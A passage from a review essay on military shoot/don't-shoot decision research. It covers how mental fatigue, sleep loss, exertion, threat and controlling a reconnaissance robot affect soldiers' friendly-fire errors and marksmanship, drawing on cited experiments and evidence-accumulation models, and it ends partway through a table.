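The second tasks in the Army's early experiments lasted only minutes. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017) examined the effect of longer mental effort on 20 infantry soldiers, who fired live ammunition at Aberdeen Proving Ground. Each soldier did the SART for 49 minutes before shooting on one day and watched a 49-minute film about trains before shooting on another. The order varied between soldiers.

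The soldiers then fired from a foxhole at silhouettes 25, 50 and 100 metres away, which popped up for 0.6 seconds at a time. White lines on each silhouette formed a T with a straight stem if the soldier was supposed to shoot, or a slanted stem if he was supposed to hold fire. Soldiers were supposed to shoot four out of every five targets.

| Measure | After the film | After the SART |
|---|---|---|
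| Fired at no-shoot targets | 32% | 48% |
| Failed to fire at shoot targets | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Time to fire | 0.79 s | 0.79 s |
| Targets hit | 78.5% | 76.4% |
| Distance of shot group from target centre | 38.6 cm | 37.7 cm |
| Spread of shots within the group | 13.1 cm | 13.2 cm |

Mental fatigue changed only the friendly-fire errors by more than chance would explain. Averaged over both days, the soldiers fired at about 40% of the targets they should have spared. A soldier who completed every run in the design faced 48 such targets a day, which works out to about 15 wrong shots after the film and 23 after the SART. Those counts are much larger than the handful of errors in Kerick and Allender's experiment, so chance is a less likely explanation here.

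The soldiers rated the shooting as no more demanding after the SART than after the film. A tired sentry who tells his leader he can still shoot may therefore be answering honestly without realizing that he has become worse at deciding whom to shoot.

It is less certain whether the SART led to errors through fatigue or habit. The soldiers rated it as much harder work than the film (60 against 31), and their heart rate varied less during it, a sign of stress. But the SART also gave them 49 minutes of practice at responding to nearly everything, immediately before a shooting task with the same structure. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made more errors of this kind after practising the SART. Head and colleagues argue that the two tasks draw on the same mental resource, which compounds the fatigue. A tiring task that doesn't involve making or withholding responses,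 such as an hour of map reading, would separate the effects of fatigue from those of habit.

Head and colleagues also write that the soldiers fired faster after the SART than after the film, but the average times differed by only 2 milliseconds (792 and 794), so faster firing alone can't explain the extra errors. Soldiers who fired faster did make more errors after the SART (a correlation of −0.62), and this link was weaker after the film (−0.31), but with 20 soldiers the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

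### How evidence builds up to a shot

Signal detection theory does not fully explain these errors because it does not account for how long people look. Its formulas, applied to the group averages from the doorway experiment, give a readiness to fire, c, of 0 when enemies are rare and about −1.0 when they are common. Discrimination, d′, falls from 4.5 to 3.0. The cap was just as easy to see in both conditions, but the students looked at it for less time when enemies were common.

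Evidence-accumulation models add it. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, fitted one, the drift diffusion model, to four experiments in which students pressed a key to shoot or spare men on a screen. The model treats the decision as a running total that moves between two limits, "shoot" at the top and "don't shoot" at the bottom:

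1. The total begins at a starting point, β, measured as a fraction of the distance between the limits. A β of 0.5 is halfway and favours neither choice.
2. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence, positive if the figure seems armed and negative if it seems harmless. The average amount per second is the rate, δ. Individual moments are noisy, so the total wanders on its way.
3. The person decides when the total reaches either limit. The distance between the limits is the threshold, α.
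4. Seeing the figure in the first place and moving the finger take extra time, which the model adds at the end.

Suppose that evidence about friends builds towards "don't shoot" as fast as evidence about enemies builds towards "shoot", and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. The chance of firing at a friend is then:

F = (exp(2δβα) − 1) / (exp(2δα) − 1)

If the starting point is unbiased, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(δα)). Friendly fire therefore becomes more likely when the threshold is low, when evidence comes slowly or when the starting point is close to "shoot". The examples in the table use a threshold of 1.36 as the normal case because Pleskac and colleagues estimated that value from students who had 850 milliseconds to respond. The other values are illustrative.

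| Setting | Friends fired at | Enemies missed | Average decision time for an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (δ = 2, α = 1.36, β = 0.5) | 6% | 6% | 0.30 s |
| Lower threshold (α = 1.0) | 12% | 12% | 0.19 s |
| Start nearer "shoot" (β = 0.7) | 19% | 2% | 0.19 s |
| Slower evidence (δ = 1.5) | 12% | 12% | 0.35 s |
| Slower evidence and start nearer "shoot" (δ = 1.5, β = 0.6) | 18% | 7% | 0.30 s |

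Soldiers may fire at people they should spare because they decide on too little evidence or because they take in evidence too slowly. Both problems produce the same errors, but deciding on less evidence makes soldiers faster, while taking it in slowly makes them slower. An experiment that records only right and wrong shots therefore can't tell the two apart. The difference matters because a soldier who decides on too little evidence needs more time, while one who takes it in slowly needs a clearer view or less to do.

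Time pressure lowers the threshold. Pleskac and colleagues estimated it at 1.36 with an 850-millisecond deadline, 1.10 with 750 milliseconds, and 1.04 and 0.99 in two experiments with 630 milliseconds. The four groups of students differed in other ways too, but the order is what the model predicts. It also fits the increase in friendly fire that Kerick and Allender saw when targets appeared more briefly. Soldiers can counter this effect by taking extra time to identify a target, which armies call fire discipline and which amounts to raising the threshold in the model. But Scoop, a New Zealand news site, quoted William Helton, one of the experimenters, as saying that a soldier who waits too long may be shot by an armed enemy.

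A high share of enemies should move the starting point towards "shoot", since a person who expects an enemy needs less evidence to confirm one. As expected, the students in the doorway fired sooner, spared fewer friends and missed very few enemies, though Wilson and colleagues did not fit the model to their data. When Pleskac and colleagues used scoring that favoured shooting, with students losing 40 points for sparing an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one, the students' starting points lay nearer "shoot". In *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues* (2025), 54 people looked for faint circles in a pattern after a cue that indicated how likely the circles were. The more predictive the cue, the further their starting point moved.

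Some studies place the effect of expectation later than the start of the decision. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, combined brain recordings with the model and concluded that expectation changes how fast evidence builds. Pleskac and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about race. In two of their experiments, evidence for shooting built up faster when a Black man held the gun than when a White man did, but the starting point was no nearer "shoot" for Black men. If expectation works this way in soldiers, it affects how they interpret a figure while they are looking at it, and a warning beforehand to stay neutral may not be enough.

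Of these effects, the least well supported is that a second task slows the gathering of evidence. Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment*, found that people who had to change lanes and judge an image at nearly the same time were slower at both. Gathering evidence more slowly would cause that delay, but one decision waiting for the other would also cause it. The Chicago students who judged numbers while deciding whether to shoot made more errors of both kinds under a fixed deadline, which also fits slower gathering of evidence.

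When the soldiers in Head and colleagues' study were tired, friendly fire rose while misses and time to fire stayed the same. No single change in the table produces this pattern, but the last row shows that two changes together can. If tired soldiers took in evidence more slowly and leaned a little further towards firing, the effects on misses and time to fire would cancel out, and only friendly fire would rise. This is one explanation that fits the averages, and a proper test would fit the model to each soldier's shots.

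### Do repetitive targets exaggerate the problem?

In these experiments, figures appear every few seconds, a single sign marks each one as friend or enemy, and the experimenter asks participants to respond quickly. Participants can't take cover, shout a challenge or wait to see what the figure does next, and they face no penalty for shooting a friend. Biggs (2022) points out in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* that this format builds in several assumptions about the use of force. Enemies appearing at a steady pace may also create the habit of firing that the experimenters then measure.

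The effect of the enemy share does not depend entirely on that rhythm. *Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors* (2021) analysed a variety of simulated military training scenarios, and the ratio of hostile to non-hostile people still predicted whether a shooter would hit someone they should have spared. The number of shots fired and the type of scenario also predicted this, which supports the critics' point that format matters. Wilson and colleagues argue that their own results may understate the problem because the students they tested were in no danger. They cite an experiment in which people shot more friends when simulated return fire gave them an electric shock. They add that trained soldiers might do worse than students because practice makes them faster.

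The objection applies more to the size of the error rates than to their direction. Head and colleagues' infantrymen fired at a third of the no-shoot targets even when rested, but they had 0.6 seconds to read the angle of a white line. A squad that sees a comrade in a familiar uniform for several seconds should do far better, as Kerick and Allender's soldiers did with coloured silhouettes. Error rates of 32% or 48% should therefore not be used to estimate battlefield casualties. The comparisons within each experiment apply better to combat. They showed that friends were at greater risk when enemies were common and when soldiers were mentally tired.

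### Teaching people to stop

If shooters fail to hold back, practice at holding back might help. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) tested this in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, using a Nintendo Wii game in which players shoot armed people and spare civilians. Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) reports that 88 young adults played the game, spent three one-hour sessions over three days on computer exercises, and played again. The group that practised holding back responses shot fewer civilians than before, while the group that practised visual search did not change.

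The trained players also shot more of the right targets, so they had not just become reluctant to fire. People who reported more symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder gained the most. The researchers did not know how long the benefit would last, and the players had already tried the game used on the last day.

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff found that the ability to withhold a response already under way predicted who shot civilians, whereas restlessness and finger tapping did not. They describe the underlying fault as an "itchy brain" rather than an itchy trigger finger. Wilson and colleagues blame a failure of motor control, but both groups mean that the person starts to fire and cannot stop in time.

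Biggs and Pettijohn (2022) found in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions* that the ability to stop a response is partly separate from the ability to respond quickly. Stopping ability better predicted how many people a shooter hit by mistake, while response speed better predicted how many lethal shots landed on real threats. Marksmanship and the number of shots fired did not explain the link. According to *Shooting the Wrong Person*, Tactical Science's summary of the work, the sample was 62 active-duty Navy personnel, and each standard deviation of stopping ability predicted about 0.3 standard deviations fewer mistakes. If the abilities are separate, training soldiers to stop would not necessarily slow their responses.

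Training has also helped professionals with real weapons. *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) reports a significant improvement among law enforcement officers who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons before and after cognitive training. Results from police officers on a range may not apply to infantry in a firefight, and a review of the subject by Zanesco and colleagues (2025) describes the evidence that inhibition training reduces wrong shots as initial. The soldiers in their study were about to enter a trial of mindfulness training, but the 2025 results all come from tests before it began.

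Another approach is to teach people where to look, which in the model should make evidence accumulate faster. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that correct decisions, whether to shoot or to hold fire, were associated with quick and precise attention to the right place. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect raised the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. Skilled shooters may look at the hands because they are already skilled, so this association alone does not show that teaching people where to look improves their decisions. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2022) tested such training on police cadets with live ammunition. Cadets who practised controlling their gaze and attention made better decisions afterwards, but did not improve at hitting a plain geometrical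 target quickly. Cadets who had traditional firearms training instead did improve at that task.

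## What do sleep loss, exertion and threat add to mental load?

Unlike most people in the shooting experiments, soldiers in combat are often short of sleep, out of breath and at risk of being shot. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) warned that operating new electronic equipment would add mental work on a battlefield that was already extremely stressful. How much a radio call or a robot's video impairs a soldier's performance there depends partly on how sleep loss, exertion and threat have already affected the soldier's decisions and aim.

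### Sleep loss

Much of the evidence comes from Hell Week, part of the selection course for US Navy SEALs, a special operations force. Trainees work around the clock in the cold and wet and hardly sleep. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, tested 68 trainees before that week and again about 73 and 81 hours into it. After 72 hours, each trainee took either a placebo or a pill containing 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine.

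In one test, the trainees watched for targets and had 2 seconds to respond to each. Before Hell Week they caught 18 of 20, and after 73 hours they caught 10.6 on average. Their false alarms nearly tripled. Because misses and false alarms both rose, the trainees had become worse at telling targets from non-targets, which signal detection theory describes as a fall in d′. They also took 63% longer to learn a new sequence of key presses and made 23% more mistakes.

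Sleepy people have lapses, moments when they do not respond at all. In a test with four response keys, the trainees ran out of time at least 20 times as often as before. Tharion and colleagues cite a 1959 finding that sleep loss makes people slower when they set their own pace and less accurate when the task sets it. Diana Haslam's British studies of infantrymen in the 1980s, which Tharion and colleagues also cite, fit this pattern. Soldiers who fired at a stationary target in their own time shot as well after 90 hours awake as when rested. At targets that popped up and dropped again, which set the pace for them, soldiers scored 25% fewer hits between 48 and 92 hours without sleep. Haslam concluded that "shooting skill does not deteriorate but that attention does".

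However, the SEAL trainees' aim got worse. They lay prone and dry-fired a disabled rifle fitted with a laser at a small, stationary circle 5 metres away, simulating a target 46 cm wide at 50 metres. They shot when a red light came on. After 73 hours they took 2.9 seconds (50%) longer to sight the target, and their shots spread more than twice as widely. The journal version, *Caffeine effects on marksmanship during high-stress military training* (2003), covers 62 of the trainees and reports a similar delay but larger losses of accuracy. The average distance from the centre of the target grew by 38%, compared with 20% in the 1997 report, and the spread grew by 235%, compared with 136%. Both versions found that accuracy fell, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

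The Hell Week tests can't isolate how much of this damage came from sleep loss, because the trainees were also cold, wet and physically worn out, and no comparison group stayed awake in comfort. The trainees had also had little rifle training, since weapons instruction comes later in the course, and a barely learned skill may deteriorate sooner. On the other hand, more trainees quit in Hell Week than in any other week, so those coping worst had probably left before the tests.

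Marksmanship and vigilance also changed in opposite directions between the first test, late in the evening, and the second, around dawn. The trainees' rifle scores improved slightly on every measure, while their false alarms in the vigilance test increased further and their responses slowed.

Caffeine can improve soldiers' vigilance without improving their marksmanship. It is the stimulant soldiers use most, according to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 review. Trainees who took 300 mg detected 61% of the targets in the vigilance test, compared with 39.5% for those who took the placebo, but they did not shoot more accurately. In the 2003 analysis, trainees who took 200 or 300 mg sighted the target faster, but the 1997 report found no such effect. Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014), in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning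 during extended periods*, gave 20 special forces soldiers repeated doses over three nights awake, with four hours' sleep each afternoon. Caffeine improved the soldiers' alertness and reasoning but not their marksmanship with live ammunition. A tired soldier who feels alert again after taking caffeine may therefore still shoot less accurately than usual.

None of these tests required anyone to hold fire on friendly soldiers. The closest evidence on friendly fire comes from Head and colleagues' infantrymen, who were mentally tired but not sleep-deprived. The rise in false alarms suggests that sleep-deprived soldiers would shoot at more people they should spare, but a false alarm in these tests meant responding when no target was present, which is a different mistake from shooting at the wrong person.

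### Exertion and carried weight

People usually do mental tasks worse during hard exercise and often slightly better shortly afterward, according to the reviews that Mosbacher, Schneeberger and colleagues (2025) summarize in *The Impact of Physical Strain on Performance in Basic Shooting Drills*. In the studies they cite, exertion generally made shooting worse. Norwegian special forces operators fired faster and less accurately just after running at 90% of their maximum heart rate. A few studies, including one of police officers, found no effect.

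In Mosbacher and colleagues' own study, however, soldiers mostly performed better after exertion. The study tested 137 Austrian soldiers before and after an 8 km march with 43 kg of equipment, a climb over a high wall, 15 short sprints between firing positions, a 15-metre drag of a 123 kg dummy and sandbag carrying. The soldiers fired a rifle at ring targets and a pistol at armed people on a simulator, where they lost 2 points for hitting an unarmed person. After the exertion, they hit fewer unarmed people and improved on every other measure except the rifle score, which did not change significantly.

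Practice probably explains much of the improvement. The study had no control group that rested between two rounds of shooting, and only 91 of the soldiers reported having used the simulator before. Mosbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from practice may have hidden a smaller harm from exertion. Soldiers who felt more exhausted improved less at sparing unarmed people, or got worse at it, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation between soldiers. Soldiers who trained more also hit fewer unarmed people after the exertion, with correlations of about 0.2. Mosbacher and colleagues tested many such links, so some may be due to chance. Nobody outside the project can judge how large the changes were, because the Austrian military treats the average scores as security-relevant.

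By contrast, shooting accuracy fell after a much shorter effort in *Pre–Post Motor–Cognitive and Shooting Performance Patterns in Security-Force Applicants* (Němá, Kačúr and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 applicants to the security forces. The applicants shot at five steel plates 10 metres away, spent two minutes repeatedly lying down and standing up, and shot again. Their heart rates reached about 170 to 175 beats a minute. In the first session, they hit 62% of the plates with their first shot before the exercise and 42% after it. A week later, the figures were 61% and 53%. Each round had 95 first shots, so the applicants made 19 fewer hits after exercise in the first session and 8 fewer in the second.

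In the first session, the applicants did another test between the exercise and the second round of shooting, and in the second session they shot straight after the exercise. If breathlessness were the main cause of the lost hits, they should have lost more in the second session, when they had less time to recover, but they lost fewer. The week of extra experience may have helped them, and a sample of 19 is too small to rule out chance. This study also had no control group.

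The other test measured how quickly and correctly the applicants reached for lights, and they made no more errors after the exercise. This is weaker evidence that their accuracy held up than it seems, because the device adjusts its difficulty to the person's recent performance, which tends to keep the error rate steady whatever state the person is in.

Soldiers usually have to think while carrying a load. Vine, Runswick and colleagues had 12 civilian men carry 25 kg on a treadmill for three bouts of about 65 minutes, with equally long rests in between (*Cognitive, Psychophysiological, and Perceptual Responses to a Repeated Military-Specific Load Carriage*). During each bout, the men did a shoot/don't-shoot task and a memory task that resembled radio traffic. In the memory task, they heard pairs of letters in the phonetic alphabet and, at a tone, had to name the pair they had heard two pairs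 earlier.

The men's scores on the memory task changed from one bout to the next, and their balance between speed and accuracy in the shooting task shifted slightly as they walked. Time accounted for about 2% of the variation in that balance and about 23% of the variation in the mental effort the men reported. Vine and colleagues conclude that the men largely kept up their performance by trying harder, as Hockey's theory predicts for people under strain.

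### Threat

Sleep loss makes people slow and inattentive, and fear seems to make them quick. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Why Police Officers Are More Inclined to Shoot When They Are Anxious* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans tested 36 police officers with video scenes in which suspects appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In half of the test, a small cannon could fire plastic pellets at the officer.

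With the cannon on, the officers shot more of the suspects who were surrendering. They also fired sooner at armed suspects and aimed less accurately. They were more ready to shoot, which corresponds to a more negative c in signal detection theory. They looked in the same places as they did with the cannon off, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see. In the electric shock experiment, people likewise shot more friends when return fire shocked them.

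There is less evidence from soldiers. In *The effects of anxiety and exercise-induced fatigue on shooting accuracy and cognitive performance in infantry soldiers*, Nibbeling, Oudejans and colleagues (2014) tested 22 soldiers under anxiety and exertion, separately and together. Anxiety worsened their shooting, decisions and arithmetic. Exertion improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

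### Why the effects need not add up

Sleep loss, exertion, threat and a second task can together reduce a soldier's performance in combat by more than the sum of their separate effects, because soldiers can make up for each stressor with extra effort until they have no capacity to spare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rested soldier has 100 units of capacity and that watching the street and answering the radio take 80. If a sleepless night or a threat removes 15 units, the remaining 85 are enough. Together they leave 70, and the soldier starts to miss either figures in the windows or messages. An experimenter could therefore find no effect of either stressor alone and wrongly expect none from the pair.

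The sum can also be too high if one stressor offsets another. The evidence that physical work keeps a sleepy soldier awake is poor. Tharion and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which sleep-deprived people who exercised became as sleepy as those who did not, although the exercise was far milder than Hell Week.

Two stressors may also have opposite effects on the same measure. Sleep-deprived trainees took longer to shoot, while threatened police officers shot sooner. A soldier who is both sleep-deprived and afraid might therefore fire after a normal delay but still make both kinds of error, missing some enemies during lapses in attention and shooting too readily at the people they do notice.

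Experimenters would have to test such combinations directly to measure their effects. Sleep loss, exertion, threat and a second task, each present or absent, make 16 conditions, but many experiments in this field have had between 12 and 20 participants.

### The inverted U

Military writing often relies on a simpler rule, the inverted U. Performance improves with arousal up to a peak and then declines, and harder tasks reach that peak at lower arousal. The idea goes back to an experiment published by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson in 1908, in which mice learned to choose between two boxes under electric shocks of varying strength.

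The rule depends on a single scale of arousal, but the SEAL trainees were both exhausted, which suggests low arousal, and tense, which suggests high arousal. Tharion and colleagues compared the trainees' moods with those of laboratory volunteers who had been awake for 47 hours. The two groups reported similar vigour (8.4 for the trainees and 8.0 for the volunteers), but the trainees reported about twice as much tension (15.2 against 7.4) and more fatigue (21.2 against 14.3).

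The curve also fits almost any result after the fact. The Austrian soldiers improved after exertion, which could mean they had not reached their peak. The applicants in Němá and colleagues' study got worse, which could mean they had passed it. Neither group of researchers knew beforehand where the peak was. The rule doesn't help a commander either, because heart rate rises both in a soldier who has run up a hill and in one who is terrified, and the evidence suggests the two will shoot differently.

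### Live and simulated fire

Much of the evidence in this field comes from simulators. To check their simulator, Scribner and colleagues had 12 soldiers shoot at the same 18 pop-up targets, 75 to 300 metres away, on a real range and on a simulated copy of it. Each soldier completed ten runs in each setting with an M16A2 rifle, and half of them started on the real range.

| Measure | Live fire | Simulator |
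|---|---|---|
| Targets hit | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Time to first shot | 2.91 s | 3.13 s |
| Distance of shot from target centre | 65.6 cm | 40.1 cm |
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 29.1 | 26.2 |
| Rated stress (out of 100) | 14.2 | 12.7 |

Only the time to fire and the distance from the centre differed by more than chance would explain. The hit rates look almost identical, but with 12 soldiers, the published statistics are consistent with a true gap of up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. A gap that size would not cancel out an effect as large as the 22-point drop in hits when Kerick and Allender shortened the exposures, but it could hide or mimic a small one.

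The timing is also odd, because the average shot in the simulator came after 3.13 seconds but targets stayed up for only 3. The soldiers' consent form lists exposures of 2, 3 and 5 seconds, which may explain this. The times are more useful for comparing the two settings than for measuring how fast a soldier shoots.

The soldiers' live shots landed 25 cm further from the centre on average than their simulator shots but hit just as often. A few wild misses could explain this, because they would raise the average distance but barely change the number of hits. Scribner and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the soldiers' aim and some to wind and weather. Hit rates may therefore carry over from a simulator better than measures of spread, and most of the Hell Week accuracy losses were measured as spread, using a laser on a disabled rifle.

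Scores may not carry over even from one kind of shooting to another. Scribner and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which riflemen's scores at known distances correlated only 0.2 with their scores on pop-up targets, so one score accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other.

All of the targets in Scribner and colleagues' comparison were enemies, so it can't be used to check a simulator's friendly-fire rates. The soldiers also had no second task, so it is unclear whether arithmetic or a radio message would disturb them equally on a live-fire range and in a simulator. Live ammunition hardly raised their stress. A live-fire range is louder and less forgiving than a simulator, but it doesn't expose soldiers to an enemy trying to kill them.

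### How much scores vary from day to day

A person's score varies between visits even when nothing else changes, and an experimenter who wants to detect the effect of a heavy pack has to know by how much. In *The Development, and Day-to-Day Variation, of a Military-Specific Auditory N-Back Task*, Vine, Coakley and colleagues measured this variation for the memory task and the shoot/don't-shoot task from the load-carriage study. They tested 28 university students and staff on three seated visits, and 12 of them on three more visits while they walked at 6.5 km an hour without a load.

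The average scores did not differ significantly between visits. Vine and colleagues also tested for equivalence, meaning evidence that any difference was smaller than a chosen limit, here half a standard deviation. The seated participants' share of correct shoot/don't-shoot responses passed that test but the walkers' share did not, so it is unclear whether the walkers' share differed between visits.

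The load-carriage study also had 12 participants, all men, who carried 25 kg on their backs. If a sample that small can't establish that decisions are stable from one ordinary day to the next, it can't establish that the load didn't impair them either. The men may have largely maintained their performance, as the study concluded, but the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

In the seated part of the study, the participants' balance between speed and accuracy also improved between the first practice run and the last visit, and stabilized only after two full practice runs. If an experiment lacks such practice, or lacks a control group, researchers can mistake learning for an effect of the stressor, as may have happened with the Austrian soldiers.

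### What an experiment cannot reproduce

The consent form for the live-fire comparison shows how far the test was from combat. Under its terms, the risks would be lower than in ordinary field training, soldiers would get a break of at least five minutes between conditions, and testing would end if the heat passed a set limit. Staff would stay close by to help, and soldiers could withdraw at any time without penalty.

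Any ethics committee would insist on such terms, but they remove much of what makes combat stressful. A soldier under fire can't withdraw. Experimenters can keep volunteers awake, load them with weight and sting them with pellets, but they can't make volunteers believe they are about to die, let them watch a friend bleed, or make a wrong shot kill someone. That last difference could bias results in either direction, because a volunteer who knows the figure in the doorway is a research assistant may shoot more freely than a soldier who would have to live with the mistake.

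Field exercises come closer to combat than laboratory experiments do. Hell Week was frightening, cold and exhausting in a way that no laboratory is, and the trainees' large losses in performance suggest that short experiments on comfortable volunteers understate the damage. But the researchers controlled only the caffeine, so they could not separate the effects of the different hardships.

The laboratory findings least likely to hold in combat are those in which a second task made no difference. Kerick and Allender's soldiers did sums as a second task without losing accuracy, but soldiers on their third day without sleep might not manage it. It is safer to predict that short target exposures will reduce accuracy in combat, because extra effort cannot bring back a target that drops after 2 seconds.

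## What happens to shooting when the soldier also runs a robot?

In most of the shooting experiments, people heard the second task, so their eyes could stay on the targets, but a robot sends back pictures that someone has to look at. The US Army faced this problem in the early 2000s, when it planned Future Combat Systems, a family of lighter vehicles with small crews, which it cancelled in 2009. A tank platoon would have had three tanks with nine soldiers in total, plus an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle. The commander, driver or gunner of one tank would have had to run that vehicle on top of their own work.

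### A gunner with capacity to spare

In 2005 Diane Mitchell of the Army Research Laboratory used IMPRINT, a program that simulates a crew's tasks and estimates each member's workload as the tasks overlap, to find which crew member could best take on the robot. The gunner was overloaded least often, so Mitchell concluded that the gunner could control the robot. But the simulated gunner sometimes stopped searching for targets to attend to the robot. Chen, in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, calls the gunner's main job "local security", which means watching the ground around the vehicle for threats, and warns that dropping it in a real operation could be catastrophic for the crew.

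Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, describe the laboratory's method. The researcher compares the existing design with a new one by simulating a scenario that includes all the tasks a crew does at once and the events that would change its goals. The simulation can show that two tasks interfere with each other, but not how much worse real people would do each task, because that depends on what they choose to neglect.

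### Gunnery with and without a robot

Joyner (2006) tested Mitchell's result on people in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control*. Twenty students at the University of Central Florida, 17 men and 3 women, did both gunnery and robot control tasks in a simulator. Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory, who supported the thesis, later published the experiment with Joyner.

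The students sat in front of two screens. The right-hand one showed the view from a tank moving along a 4.3 km route for about 15 minutes. With a joystick, students could turn the view through a full circle, zoom in and fire. They had to shoot 10 enemy targets and report 10 neutral vehicles or civilians aloud. At times the experimenter also ordered them to fire at something beyond their line of sight, which required switching to another view. To simulate talk with the rest of the crew, a voice asked a question roughly every 33 seconds, such as whether a radio call sign was one the student had to remember.

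The left-hand screen showed the robot, which the students ran in three different ways:

- When monitoring, they only watched the robot's video and reported any targets while it drove itself along a route.
- With the semi-autonomous robot, they also watched the video, but the robot stopped at checkpoints to scan the area. Software picked out possible targets and sounded an alert, and the student examined the images, marked the enemies on a map and sent a report.
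- When teleoperating, they steered the robot with a second joystick, found the targets without software, and marked and reported them.

Every student did the gunnery task by itself and with each kind of robot control, in varying order, after about two hours of training on an earlier day.

| Measure | Gunnery alone | Monitoring | Semi-autonomous robot | Teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnery targets found, out of 20 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
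| Change from gunnery alone | – | −10% | −27% | −31% |
| Human targets found with the robot | – | 63% | 52% | 62% |
| Score on the spoken questions | 92.5% | 92.1% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Rated workload | 22.4 | 29.1 | 35.5 | 43.0 |

Running a robot reduced the number of targets students hit by about 30%, whether the robot drove itself or they steered it. Steering was slightly worse, by two thirds of a target. Students also answered fewer of the spoken questions correctly, but Joyner does not report which kind they got wrong.

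Scores fell by 1.4 targets when students monitored the robot's video, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. With 20 students, the true loss could be anything from zero to nearly three targets. This result doesn't show that monitoring has no effect on shooting, but monitoring clearly reduces scores less than running the robot does. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, again found that people did best on their other tasks, and reported the lowest workload, when they only watched the video.

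The gunnery score counts the targets that students found without separating enemies from neutral targets, and Joyner does not report how many neutral targets the students fired at. The experiment is therefore evidence about missed threats but not about friendly fire. If students overlooked enemies and neutral targets at the same rate, they missed about two more enemies in 15 minutes when they also steered the robot. Even without a robot, they missed almost a third of the targets, so the gunnery was already demanding.

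### The robot's work suffered too

Each student also ran the robot without gunnery, half of them using the semi-autonomous robot and half using teleoperation. Students using the semi-autonomous robot found 80% of its targets when that was their only job and 68% when they also did the gunnery. Joyner, Chen and McCauley-Bell (2006), in *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment*, report the same two figures. With teleoperation, the share fell from 82% to 74%. That drop was not statistically significant, but the analysis included only eight students, so it could easily have missed a loss of that size.

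These percentages understate the decline on the robot task because they count only the targets at checkpoints that the students completed. With gunnery added, students completed about one checkpoint fewer out of six. If the targets were spread evenly over the checkpoints, the total number found with the robot fell by more than a quarter in both modes, nearly as much as the gunnery score.

Joyner also varied how many civilians and civilian vehicles surrounded the robot's targets. When there were three for every enemy instead of one, the share of the robot's targets that students found was about 7 percentage points lower. They also found about half a target fewer in the gunnery task, but that difference could be due to chance. Joyner had expected the harder robot task to hurt gunnery too. Having to look at the robot's screen at all may have hurt gunnery more than what was on it did.

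### Why did the semi-autonomous robot find the fewest targets?

Joyner expected teleoperation to give the worst results, since the student had to drive as well as search. It did not, and to find out why, Joyner separated the targets at the checkpoints from those along the road between them. At the checkpoints, students found 61% of the targets with the semi-autonomous robot and 68% by teleoperation, a difference that could be due to chance. Along the road, they found 35% with the semi-autonomous robot and 52% by teleoperation.

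Joyner's explanation is over-reliance. The software alerted students to possible targets at the checkpoints, and they may have waited for the next alert instead of watching the video in between. The monitoring results give this some support. The robot also drove itself during monitoring, but without alerts, and the students found as many human targets as when they steered, so self-driving alone did not make them stop looking. However, the students who monitored also had more time for the video, because they had no images to examine or reports to send.

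Another explanation doesn't involve trust in the software. A student steering the robot had to watch the road and so would see the people beside it, but when the robot steered itself, the student could look away and had good reason to, with a gunnery task to do. Joyner did not record where the students looked or how long they spent on each task, so the experiment can't show whether they trusted the software too much or divided their attention sensibly.

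The gap is also less certain than the thesis suggests. Joyner reports that chance would produce the difference along the road about 2% of the time, but the average difference and standard error in the same table give about 8%. For human targets overall, the difference between the semi-autonomous and teleoperated robots also misses the usual 5% threshold, at about 8%. Only the comparison with monitoring is clear. The safest reading is that, when the operator had another job, semi-autonomous control did not give the improvement people expect from automation.

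The semi-autonomous robot lowered rated workload from 43.0 to 35.5, but it found fewer people. A commander who asked the crew only which robot was easier to run might not notice this.

### Do some people cope better?

Joyner gave the students two tests of spatial ability, the skill of picturing how things look from another position, which helps people understand a robot's camera view. One was a computer test of orientation. In the other, students judged whether pairs of drawings showed the same cube rotated. They also rated their own attention control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks, in a questionnaire.

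Students with higher scores on the orientation test found more gunnery targets in every condition. But the robot cost both groups about the same:

| Orientation score | Students | Gunnery alone | With teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
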